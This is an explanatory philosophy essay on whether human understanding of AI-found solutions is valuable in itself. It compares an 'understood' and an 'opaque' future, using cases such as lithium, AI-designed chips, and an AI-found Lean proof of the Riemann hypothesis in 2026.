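# Living with AI-built solutions that no human understands, and whether understanding is valuable in itself

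## Two futures that differ only in what people understand

To understand something is to grasp how or why it is so. People who understand something can usually do more with it, so it has been hard to tell how much of the value of understanding comes from its use. AI systems have begun to separate understanding from use. They now produce drug candidates, circuit designs and mathematical proofs that work, and in some cases no human can say how or why. If this became normal, people might live long, safe and prosperous lives in a world that runs on solutions nobody understands. Would that future be worse than one with the same benefits in which people did understand the solutions? The question belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy that asks what is good and why, though it also draws on the philosophy of science.

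### One disease, treated twice

Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, is a useful case because doctors understand it unusually well. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in nearly all patients, pieces of chromosomes 9 and 22 change places, which fuses two genes. The fused gene codes for an enzyme that never switches off and makes blood cells multiply. The drug imatinib blocks this enzyme. Before drugs of this kind, about 10 to 20 per cent of patients lived for ten years after diagnosis; the ten-year relative survival rate is now 92 per cent. Some patients relapsed on imatinib, and researchers soon worked out that many had done so because the fused gene had mutated and the drug no longer bound well to the enzyme. Chemists later designed another drug, ponatinib, to work against a mutation that had made imatinib and several of its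 successors ineffective.

Suppose AI systems have found a treatment this good for every disease. In one future, a doctor can give each patient the kind of explanation that exists for leukaemia. If the patient asks what would happen after a relapse, or why her brother needs a different pill, the doctor can answer or find a colleague who can. This is the understood future, in which people are well off and some of them can explain the systems they depend on.

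In the other future, the patient takes the same pill and lives just as long. If she relapses, an AI system names a second pill, and that one works too. Her doctor knows the dose, the side effects and the share of patients who recover, but no one, including her doctor and researchers at universities and drug companies, knows why either pill works. This is the opaque future, in which people are equally well off but no human can explain how the systems they depend on work.

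In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a proof that a computer can check, or the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged. It never explains why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use the answers, and that they should. But they argue that a world that relied on the oracle, though it would have knowledge, would have lost something that science exists to provide.

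The physicist David Deutsch described one of the older, weaker oracles in the literature in the 1990s. In Deutsch, *The Theory of Everything*, an extraterrestrial visitor leaves behind a device that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. His main complaint about it is practical. Engineers could use the device to learn that their spaceship will explode on take-off, but to work out how to prevent the explosion, they would need to understand how the ship was supposed to fly. This complaint does not apply to Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, because people could simply ask it for a ship that does not explode. Anyone who still objects needs another reason, such as Deutsch's view that explaining reality is the purpose of a scientific theory and prediction only part of the method, though the spaceship example does not support that view.

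*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) also opens with a predicting oracle, and its authors write that, as scientists, they "would not be satisfied with the oracle itself". This is good evidence of what scientists want, but it doesn't settle whether they would be missing anything of value if they stopped wanting it.

### What both futures have in common

The comparison is informative only if nothing but understanding varies. Both futures therefore have the same welfare, safety, consent and power to reverse course, and the same kind of maker built their systems. Some of these conditions are harder to match than they look.

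Welfare is harder to hold equal between the two futures. If understanding is itself part of a good life, people who lack it are a little worse off for that reason alone. Stipulating equal welfare would either settle the question in advance or give people in the opaque future other goods to make up for the lack. So "well off" here covers health, length of life, income, friendship, pleasure and the rest, but not understanding itself. It does include the feelings that come with understanding. If doctors in one future enjoy explaining things, doctors in the other get as much enjoyment from something else.

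Equal safety means that treatments fail equally rarely in both futures and are fixed equally fast when they do. This is a large assumption, because people partly rely on understanding to catch failures. Heidari and Mohseni's oracle world, as they describe it, does not meet this condition, because nobody there could carry on if the oracle disappeared. To remove that danger, suppose that people in the opaque future keep full written instructions for every drug and can follow them without any AI, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing the chemistry.

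Patients in both futures agree to their treatment after hearing honest odds, and citizens in both have agreed to let the systems run. Either society can also go back to an older system, and doing so is equally hard in both. Heidari and Mohseni would probably object, because they hold that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. They are partly right. People in the opaque future can reject a treatment for its results, its price or its side effects, but not for bad reasoning, since nobody can follow the reasoning. The ability to criticise the reasoning comes with understanding, so it is part of the difference between the two futures, and if it matters, it counts in favour of the understood one.

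### Who made a thing, and who understands it

AI built the systems in both futures. Unease about the opaque future can easily be unease about the loss of human inventors, which both futures share. Inventing something and understanding it are separate, and there are real cases of every combination.

| | Some humans can explain how it works | No human can explain how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Humans found or designed it | Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia | Lithium for bipolar disorder |
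| AI found or designed it | Rentosertib, a candidate drug for lung scarring | Some layouts for wireless chips |

Lithium came into psychiatry when the Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it on patients with mania. He did so because of a theory about uric acid that Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls completely false, but the drug helped anyway. For two decades the leading explanation was that lithium depletes inositol, a substance in brain cells, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that another compound that lowers inositol had failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key behavioural tests. Belmaker concludes that the mechanism is still unknown after seven decades of work, and Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, also conclude that it is not fully explained. Some safety is still possible without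 an explanation. Patients died of lithium poisoning when cardiologists recommended it as a substitute for table salt, but doctors later learned to give it safely by measuring its level in the blood and keeping that level within a range they had found by trial.

Rentosertib is the opposite case, since AI did most or all of the inventing, yet people can explain the result. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick out a protein called TNIK as a target for treating the disease and to design molecules that inhibit it. In a mid-stage trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity. The drug blocks TNIK, which takes part in the scarring process, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the pocket in the protein that the molecule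 fills and the bonds that hold it there.

The chips come from a group at Princeton led by the engineer Kaushik Sengupta. Designers normally start from circuits whose behaviour they know and adjust them. Sengupta's group instead starts from what the chip has to do and uses AI to search for a circuit that does it (Princeton University, *Princeton will lead US effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, 2025). The layouts look random and often outperform conventional ones. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Engineers do understand the physics involved, which is ordinary electromagnetism, but they can't explain why this arrangement of parts does better than the ones they would have drawn.

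Things can also move from the right-hand column to the left, sometimes with help from AI. McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* describes an AI system that correctly predicted how a new antibiotic works. Jonathan Stokes, one of the researchers, says that AI had already sped up the search for candidate drugs but, until then, had done little to show what the candidates do.

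In the understood future, AI-built solutions are like rentosertib, and in the opaque future they are like Sengupta's chips. AI does the inventing in both, so someone who mourns the loss of the human inventor would object to both.

### Value in itself and value as a means

A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about or prevents, which Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes as goodness as a means to something else that is good. Lithium illustrates how much instrumental value an explanation can have. Belmaker points out that because nobody knows how lithium works, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better compound. In the opaque future, AI systems supply both, so people no longer need the explanation for those purposes.

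Something is valuable in itself if it is worth having apart from anything it leads to. A common way to explain this, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is to keep asking why a thing is good until no further reason can be given. For example, it is good that doctors know how imatinib works because they can then treat a relapse, and treating a relapse is good because the patient lives. At some point the only answer left is that something is simply good. In the opaque future the patient lives anyway, so the patient's survival is no longer a reason to value the doctors' understanding. If their understanding would still have been worth having, then understanding must be valuable in itself.

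Philosophers disagree about whether two futures that differ only in what people understand can differ in value. William Frankena's 1973 list of things that are good in themselves includes understanding, along with health, friendship, beauty and much else. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure is good in itself, would remove understanding from the list.

This kind of value is usually called "intrinsic", but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued in a 1983 essay, reprinted as Korsgaard (2012), *Two distinctions in goodness*, that people confuse two distinctions. A thing has final value if it is good as an end, and instrumental value if it is good as a means. The other distinction concerns where the value comes from. Intrinsic value comes from the thing's own nature, and extrinsic value from its relation to something else. Final value can therefore be extrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen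 (1999), *A Distinction in Value*, gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Admirers may have no use for the dress and still prize it for its own sake. If they are right to, its value is final, but it is extrinsic because it depends on the dress having been hers. An identical dress from the same shop would not have that value.

Understanding may well be like the dress. It connects a mind to some part of the world, and its worth could depend on whether the mind's account of that part is true, or on whether that part shapes people's lives. Hurka describes a strict test for intrinsic value, which asks whether a universe that contained only the state in question would be good. That is hard to judge for a universe that contains one person's grasp of how a vaccine works and no viruses. But understanding doesn't have to pass that test for someone to hold that it is worth having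 for more than its results. "Valuable in itself" is therefore used here for what Korsgaard calls final value. The term covers what other writers call "intrinsic" or "non-instrumental" value, and leaves open whether such value must come from a thing's own nature.

This choice creates two complications. First, being valued as an end is different from being valuable as an end, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note that Korsgaard's essay does not always distinguish the two. Scientists' dissatisfaction with an oracle shows that they value understanding as an end, but only suggests that it is valuable as an end. Second, in Korsgaard's example, people may treasure a beautifully enamelled frying pan for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful for cooking. If understanding were valuable in that way, AI could remove its final value by making it useless, and the opaque future would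 then lack nothing. Anyone who thinks understanding is valuable in itself has to say whether it would remain so once nobody needed it.

### Danger and loss

We can ask whether the opaque future would be dangerous, and whether it would lack something even if it were safe. Heidari and Mohseni give reasons of both sorts for preserving human understanding: it lets a community notice and correct failures, and it is an achievement worth having in its own right. They add that a society needs understanding to govern itself. If alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends people intend, were solved and people could verify that it was, they say the argument from failures would be weaker but the other two would be as strong as before.

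Whether it is safe to rely on systems nobody understands and whether understanding is valuable in itself are therefore separate questions. A hedonist can think it reckless to rely on such systems and still believe that, if the risk were gone, the future would be no worse for the lack of understanding. Someone else might judge the systems perfectly reliable but regret that nobody understands them. Engineers can measure how often a system fails and how quickly it recovers, but these measurements are not evidence about whether understanding is valuable in itself.

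Intuitions about oracles are unreliable mainly because they mix the lack of understanding with the danger it can bring. A reader who recoils from a world of unexplained cures may be picturing the day the cures stop working, and Deutsch's example of the exploding spaceship encourages this. That reaction to danger is reasonable, but it is little help in judging a future without the danger.

The difference also affects how much to spend on research into why AI-found treatments work. If danger is the only problem, that research should go where a failure would do the most harm, and it can stop once other safeguards are good enough. If understanding is valuable in itself, there is some reason to explain even a treatment that has never failed and never will. Heidari and Mohseni concede that resources spent on understanding results that already work are not available for finding new ones. In medicine,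 this could mean that somebody's cure comes later. A health ministry that accepted the delay could not truthfully tell the waiting patients that the explanation was needed to keep them safe.

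## What understanding is, and what it means that nobody has it

Pritchard (2009) argues in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* that a person can know why something happened without understanding why. In his example, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The chief is right and good at his job, and the boy has good reason to believe him, so the boy now knows why the house burned down. But he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

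Suppose the boy's father hears the same sentence. He understands it because he already knows that a bad connection can heat up and that a hot wire can set wood on fire. The boy can only repeat what the chief said, but his father can say whether the fire would have started if the family had switched off the power before they left, and whether to worry about the house next door, which the same electrician wired.

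A doctor in the opaque future is worse off than the boy. She knows only that the pill works, and no human can tell her why. The boy at least knows what caused the fire, and when he is older he can ask the chief, or any electrician, how it started the fire.

People can learn that something is true by being told, without seeing why. Philosophers call this testimony. They agree that it passes on knowledge but disagree about whether it can pass on understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) covers both sides. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to grasp things first-hand. Stephen Grimm's counterexample is someone who arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and the listener immediately understands why they were late. Perhaps telling works when the listener already has the right concepts, which would explain the difference between father and son.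 People in the opaque future could ask an AI system to explain its cures, so that future assumes the answers would help them no more than the fire chief's answer helps the boy.

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that either can occur without the other. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often believe they know how a helicopter takes off or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. People in the opaque future might believe a false explanation of how their pills work and not feel that they lack understanding, even though they do.

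### Understanding as a set of abilities

Alison Hills describes what the father has and the boy lacks as a set of abilities. Suppose that *p* is true because of *q*: the house burned down because the wiring was faulty. On her account, someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain in their own words why *p*
- conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true
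- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, where the facts differ a little from *p* and *q*
- give *q* as the explanation when they learn that *p*
- give the right explanation in a similar case.

The boy can say that the wiring caused this fire if someone asks him. But he can't explain similar cases, which are the best test of whether a person has grasped a connection or only memorised it.

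Naval doctors failed that test with scurvy. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts how the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, in what many regard as the first randomised controlled study in medicine. The British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed because people had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and nobody could explain the failures. Doctors knew that lemons worked, but they could not predict whether boiled juice or limes would work too, because they did not know that the active ingredient was vitamin C, which chemists identified in 1933. A good enough AI adviser would have saved the sailors by telling the navy to stop boiling the juice, but the doctors would still have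 been unable to work that out for themselves.

De Regt is more interested in the skill of using a theory. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they understand the theory that explains it, and understanding a theory means being able to work with it. Similarly, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. On this view, getting theories from AI systems would not be enough to give us understanding. If an AI system produced a complete and correct theory of the immune system that no immunologist could use, nobody would understand immunity any better than before.

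Finn Dellsén applies the idea to science as a whole. Alexander Bird defends the influential view that science makes progress by accumulating knowledge. Dellsén argues that it makes progress when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. By Bird's standard, science in the opaque future is progressing quickly, since every cure that passes its trials adds to what people know. Heidari and Mohseni, who side with Dellsén, would call most of this only potential progress. They call a claim a "verified finding" if people have checked that it is correct by accepted methods, and an "understood finding" if people can also explain, defend and contest it. The opaque future has many verified findings but very few understood ones.

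Dellsén's definition may still allow for some understanding in the opaque future, because it includes the words "or predict". Doctors can predict which patients on lithium are in danger of poisoning, even without an explanation of how the drug works, and that may count as a little understanding. People in the opaque future could have a good deal of this sort of understanding, but they would lack explanations.

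### Understanding as knowledge of explanations

Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers have made too much of these abilities. In his view, understanding why something is so means knowing a correct explanation of it. He agrees that this takes abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", because scientists routinely use them to test explanations and discard bad ones. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that even ordinary knowledge involves an ability to keep track of the facts. For example, a person knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have got the colour right had it been different.

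The boy is an obvious problem for Khalifa, since he seems to know a correct explanation of the fire. Bradford Skow gives a similar case, in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid but doesn't understand why it turned red, because they have no idea how acid does that. Grimm thinks Skow sets the bar too high. A cook can understand that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry, and if that does not count as understanding, then people understand very little of their daily lives. Paulina Sliwa replies that people in such cases do understand, though perhaps not a lot. This fits the idea that understanding grows as knowledge becomes fuller and better connected. On that view, an electrician who examined the ruins and worked out the cause would understand the fire better than the boy simply because she knew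 more about it.

These replies work better for the onions than for the fire. The cook can predict that her eyes will stop watering if she leaves the kitchen, and that a friend's will start if he comes in. The boy can't make similar predictions about faulty wiring, which seems to be why people hesitate to say that he understands. Khalifa could answer that the cook just knows more about onions than the boy knows about wiring. It is hard to think of a case that would settle whether her predictions show a special skill or just more knowledge.

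Khalifa and Hills can agree that people in the opaque future do not understand their cures, because nobody there knows the explanations or has the ability to use them. They would disagree about how easily this could change. If Khalifa is right, a doctor who learned one correct explanation, perhaps from an AI system, would already understand something about that cure. For Hills, she would also have to be able to use the explanation, and being able to recite even a thousand correct pages would not be enough.

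They would also describe the loss differently. For Khalifa it is a loss of knowledge, so anyone who already thinks knowledge is valuable in itself has a reason to prefer the future in which people understand the solutions. If understanding is a skill, its defenders have to explain why people should want a skill they no longer need. Pritchard's answer is that exercising it is an achievement.

### Opaque to whom, and when

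A technical use of "opaque" in the philosophy of computing comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). It defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know, at that time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are, roughly, the steps someone would need to know to check or justify the result. The definition is relative to both a person and a time. A tax calculation may be opaque to the taxpayer but not to her accountant, and it may stop being opaque to a trainee accountant between January and June.

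Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Study can overcome the trainee's difficulty but not essential opacity. Humphreys thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because their calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

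Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a newer example. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey in real time the steps that lead to an output. This makes the models opaque in Humphreys's first sense, but they may not be essentially opaque, because someone with enough time and money might be able to reconstruct the steps later.

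Knowing *all* the relevant elements of a process is a very high standard. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is better thought of as a matter of degree. One person may know more of the steps than another, and the same person may learn more of them over time. When a process is essentially opaque, people may be able to make it less opaque, but human limits prevent them from making it fully transparent.

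A process can be opaque in Humphreys's sense while people understand its subject well. No meteorologist can follow every step of a weather simulation, yet meteorologists can explain what a cold front does. The opaque future therefore has to involve more than computers whose steps nobody can follow. In it, humanity as a whole has no explanation, even in outline, of how its medicines or power grids work.

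It also matters how long the systems stay opaque. If they are opaque only for now, people could come to understand them by working at it, and some would say that having understanding so easily available is nearly as good as having it already. The opaque future is starkest if the systems are essentially opaque, because then no human could ever explain them, however long they studied, and that consolation is gone.

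### That it works, how it works, and why this one

San Pedro also points out that opacity is a property of processes, not of equations or algorithms in themselves. This is useful for thinking about AI-designed products, because people may fail to understand either of two processes: the one by which an AI system arrived at the design, and the one by which the product does its job.

Kaushik Sengupta's group used AI to design wireless chips. Engineers can find out *that* one of these chips works by building it and measuring the signal. They don't need a theory of its layout, just as James Lind didn't need to know why lemons cured scurvy to find out that they did.

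It is harder to say *how* Sengupta's chips work. In one sense engineers know, since they can calculate the behaviour of a given layout from known laws. But when they assemble a chip from familiar circuits, they can also say what each part is for. With Sengupta's chips, they may have the laws and the measurements and still not know what each odd-looking shape contributes.

We can also ask why the chip has this layout and not one of the countless others. The search found that this layout did the job well, but that doesn't explain what it has that a worse layout lacks. An engineer who understood the difference could say which changes would ruin the chip and which would make no difference, and she might even improve it. Without that understanding, she can run the search again with a new target and accept whatever comes out.

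This last kind of ignorance is easier to separate from the others in chess. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, observes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain why an engine prefers one move to another in a complex position. They know the rules and can see where the piece went and what it now attacks, but they trust the move because the engine wins.

The gap in understanding is different with AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists know its predictions are good, and the predicted structures have taught them a lot about proteins. But AlphaFold2 learned by finding correlations between sequence and structure in some 170,000 known structures, and, as Boge and Mosig argue, it does not provide the mechanism by which a protein folds. Biologists can therefore use it to understand proteins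 better without understanding folding any better.

People can sometimes learn what an AI system has discovered without seeing how it works inside. In an example from Boge and Mosig, physicists trained neural networks to pick out particle signals from background data. Performance hardly improved when the physicists added certain physical quantities to the training data, but it collapsed when they statistically removed the same kind of information. Evidently the networks had already been getting this information from the data, though the physicists still could not say how the networks had acquired or stored it.

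Opaque AI therefore does not have to lead to a future in which nobody understands the solutions it finds. If researchers could study AI-found cures in this way and work out why they worked, the cures might become well understood even if the AI remained opaque. Something like this is already true of rentosertib, which chemists can explain without knowing what went on inside the AI that designed it.

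Sengupta's chips are a mild example of what people in the opaque future would face, because his engineers lack only part of the explanation. People in that future would know very little about their systems except that they work.

### What a community has to keep

Nobody understands every treatment in a large hospital, so it would be unreasonable to require one person to understand all the systems a society lives by. Heidari and Mohseni therefore treat understanding as something a community has, with different members grasping different parts. They repeat the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that "group understanding" becomes an empty phrase if no member has to grasp anything. To avoid this, they require that the parts be spread among human members and that the community as a whole be able to check and contest the result. Even a well-indexed library of correct AI reports would not meet these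 requirements.

They divide this understanding into three dimensions. Comprehension means that people can explain a claim, including its assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment means that they can challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention means that the community can keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

Comprehension is close to what Hills means by explaining something in one's own words. Critical assessment requires more, since a student may explain a theory fluently without knowing how to look for a flaw in it. Capability retention also concerns whether understanding lasts, because a community may understand its medicines now but train nobody to understand them in the future.

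Heidari and Mohseni think people will often still be able to comprehend AI-generated results, and that relying too much on AI will more readily erode the other two dimensions. If so, a society moving towards the opaque future might not notice at first. Its doctors could still explain to patients reasonably well how a drug works, long after they could no longer tell whether the explanation was wrong.

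People in the opaque future keep written instructions for every drug, and these would preserve some capability. But in discussing mathematics, Heidari and Mohseni expect a community to be able to extend an AI's methods to new problems as well as reproduce its argument, and instructions alone don't give people that ability. If a virus changed so that the old vaccine no longer worked, people who had just the instructions could only make more of it.

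## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was checked before it was understood

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many people regard as the most important problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain it. Other mathematicians confirmed within a day that it was correct, but no mathematician could explain why it worked, so they set about finding out. Hardly anyone's health or safety depends on the answer, so the case gives some idea of what people want from understanding when they aren't in danger.

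### What the hypothesis says

A prime is a whole number above 1, such as 7 or 13, that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. It predicts about 78,628 primes below one million, and the true count is 78,498, an error of 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes this as the best possible limit on the error.

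Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. At some of these points, called zeros, the function equals zero. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others, as Quanta Magazine explains, have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that this real part is exactly one half, which would put them all on a single vertical line. A zero to the right of the line would mean that the primes stray further from the formula that estimates how many there are than the hypothesis allows.

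### What a proof checker establishes

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. In ordinary papers, mathematicians skip steps that experts can fill in, but in Lean every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel checks them all.

People still have to check that the code proves what its author claims. Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

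On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced that the proof had passed on all four counts. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) states that experts had vetted the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib, and that dozens of people had compiled the code. Several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished in under 28 minutes. A person would need more than six months to read the proof at one line a second without sleeping.

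These checks show that every step follows, but not which steps matter or why anyone would have thought of trying them, because the kernel checks a brilliant idea in the same way as a line of routine algebra. Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). That leaves mathematicians with less of an explanation than the boy in Pritchard's example, who had heard that the wiring was to blame.

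Lean's guarantee also covers only the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on an earlier AI result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying written proof, so checking one did not show that the other was correct. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof, but anyone who now writes a readable version has to show that it is correct too.

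On the day Alpöge announced the correct proof, which mathematicians could not follow, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a rival proof of 940 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could follow this one, and one of them had been reading it for months, but it was wrong. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and McBurnett recounts that about ninety people and their coding agents later found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

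### Making the proof readable

Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but he said it "far outpaced" him near the end. He first said that he had not released a written version of the proof because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000.

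The mathematician Terence Tao calls a proof "digested" when people have worked through it and absorbed it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well digested they were on the day of the announcement, and put the Riemann proof last. He expected its digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to talk to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected digestion to take years.

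On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a new, much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. The release has a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable one of 300,000, which is why reports of its length differ (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Even the readable edition is less than a fiftieth of the length of the original, so nearly all of the first proof was unnecessary. Shortening a proof makes it quicker to check but, past some point, harder to follow, as the fourfold difference between the two editions suggests.

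Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has also written a guide in ordinary mathematical prose. The first version, of 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He wrote the guide with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini, and followed it with a 45-page outline of Sernau's shorter proof. Claude also drafted a 73-page account under the direction of Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, who lists the steps in it that are still taken on trust. AI therefore did much of the work of both finding and explaining the proof.

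Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes. Over long stretches of numbers, however far out, it stays below a limit only slightly larger than the square root.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would make the sum rise above that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
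3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. A zero on the left would have a partner on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses a series of linked constructions called theta lifts. The number of lifts is about the square root of the number in question. Rubinstein's guide reduces this step to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation of the theorem in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but she too states that she has not derived the crucial arithmetic bound.

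Twelve days after the announcement, mathematicians could answer some "what if" questions about the proof, such as what would go wrong if a zero lay off the line. But Rubinstein and Holtz had not yet written a human-readable explanation of why the limit in the first step holds. Buzzard's remark was a little out of date, although the part that nobody had fully explained still contained most of the new ideas.

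Heidari and Mohseni's labels fit the proof well on 21 November but less well afterwards. The proof was a verified finding as soon as it passed the checks, but by December only some parts were also understood findings, so labelling the steps separately would be more informative. Heidari and Mohseni allow a community to share the work of understanding, so no one person would have to master every step. Mastering them all would be difficult, since the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio.

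The new written accounts do not by themselves show that anyone understands the proof. Hadari and Koberda (2026) argue in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that even a sophisticated explanation does not establish that the person who posted it understands it. Readers used to take a paper as a sign that its author understood the subject, but when Claude has drafted it, they have to find out another way, such as by asking the author questions.

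### The four-colour theorem and the October manuscripts

Mathematicians had already met proofs too long for people to check. In a famous early example, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that a map containing it needs only four colours if every smaller map does. There can therefore be no smallest exception, which means there are no exceptions at all.

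People could not check all of these cases by hand, but they had devised the strategy, so they knew what the computer was doing and why it would settle the question. The Riemann proof was easy to check, but people had to recover its strategy from the code.

The four-colour theorem gives some idea of how long a proof can remain hard to understand. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, another team cut the list of arrangements to 633 but still needed a computer to check them. A mathematician can explain the strategy, but part of the explanation for why four colours are enough is that hundreds of separate cases all happen to work out. The first step of the Riemann proof may turn out to rest on a few ideas that people can teach, or much of it may always resemble that list of cases. Sernau has shortened the proof, which makes the first outcome more likely.

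A proof can also stay opaque because nobody gets round to explaining it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems. Most of the results had come from a single prompt. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and checked that they were consistent, "not that I understood any of them". Hadari and Koberda report that mathematicians' responses ranged from enthusiasm to revulsion, and that many soon organised seminars and began to write explanations. But the manuscripts arrived much faster than people could absorb them.

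The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century and a half, so dozens of people set aside other work to study the proof. An obscure result from October may not get that attention. It may be decades before anyone understands it, even if a good graduate student could do so in a month, which is a different problem from a proof that no human could ever follow.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

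The topologist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding, and that the usual picture of definitions, theorems and proofs leaves much of this out. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose mostly because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

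Tao holds a similar view. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 2026, which McBurnett quotes, he argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing. He considers the last stage, finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable. AI has made first proofs plentiful, but journals and prizes still reward them as if they were scarce. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding. He also wants to change what is rewarded, with universities valuing "motivated explanations" as they have valued proofs of open problems.

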